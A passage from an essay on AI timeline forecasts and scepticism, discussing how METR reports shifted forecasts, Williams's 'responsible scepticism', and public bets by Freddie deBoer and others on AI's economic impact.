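The institute also asked its panel before METR's November reports, which moved Lifland's median by about three years. That shift counts against *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), which argues that the dispute is fundamentally philosophical because people disagree about how technology develops in general, how far ahead it can be predicted, and whether a machine could be intelligent at all. Technical reports would not have moved Lifland if the dispute were entirely philosophical. The argument better fits the gap between him and the institute's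 panel, since both had years of the same public trends to look at. Fisher and Severini also warn about long extrapolations, citing the historian Henry Adams, who inferred a general law of acceleration from the doubling of coal output and predicted in 1909 that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

### A scepticism that could turn out wrong

Williams defends what he calls responsible scepticism. He splits the enthusiasts' view into three claims: that AI will soon automate the work of improving AI, that this will quickly produce systems far beyond human ability, and that society will change radically soon afterwards. He accepts the direction of all three but doubts the speed and scale they predict. He starts from the premise that very large, very fast changes are rare. He admits that he knows of no knockdown argument against the enthusiasts, and concludes that governments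 and others have to allow for the possibility that the enthusiasts are right.

This position has the advantage that another impressive model doesn't refute it, but the weakness that hardly anything would unless its holder specifies what counts as slow. A transformation that took thirty years would fit it well and one that took two years would not, but for anything in between, a sceptic needs to have named a figure beforehand.

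Freddie deBoer, a much fiercer sceptic, did name figures. In February 2026 he offered Scott Alexander a bet that the American economy would still be normal on 14 February 2029. He chose economic statistics because "AGI" has no scientific definition and lets people move the goalposts, as Kling records in *AI and the Economy*. To win, deBoer needs every one of his conditions to hold. zeshen, in *zeshen's Shortform*, quotes several of them:

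- Unemployment is no higher than 18%.
- No official occupational category has lost half its jobs.
- Output, after inflation, is between 30% below and 35% above its level in February 2026.
- Productivity has not grown by more than 8% in any year, or by 20% over the three years.

The limits are generous to deBoer. Output could grow by 10% a year for three years and stay within its range, though the United States has not grown that fast over any three years since the Second World War. But he loses if any one condition fails. zeshen would take deBoer's side of every condition except the one about occupations, because some categories are so small that at least one of them losing half its jobs would not be very unlikely. deBoer could also lose for reasons unrelated to AI. A commenter raised the same problem with *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$*, a wager that American unemployment in 2027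 would stay below 8%, which an ordinary recession could decide.

If deBoer wins the bet, he will have shown that AI did not transform the American economy within three years. That would not refute the forecasts for 2047 and 2050. It also would not refute the claim that scaling is enough, since companies may take years to adopt a system that already works. His offer to bet is better than the rule he states in the same essay, which is to take no claim about AI's consequences seriously until someone can show it happening now. If he applied that rule consistently, he could not take seriously his own view that tomorrow will be mostly like today.

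In August 2026 a group of economists, philosophers and technologists agreed on a narrower bet, set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). One side, which includes the philosopher William MacAskill, wins if American output per person grows by at least 15% within one year by the end of 2033. That side put up $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho, so it breaks even if the probability of such growth is 20%.

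None of these bets is on the premise about checkable tasks, which is closer to what LeCun, Marcus and Sutskever doubt. METR's test of designing evaluations could be the basis for one. A sceptic might bet that at the end of 2028, METR's staff, scoring designs without knowing who wrote them, will still find fewer useful ones from models than from human researchers. Anyone who expects AI to take over AI research in 2027 should be willing to take the other side.
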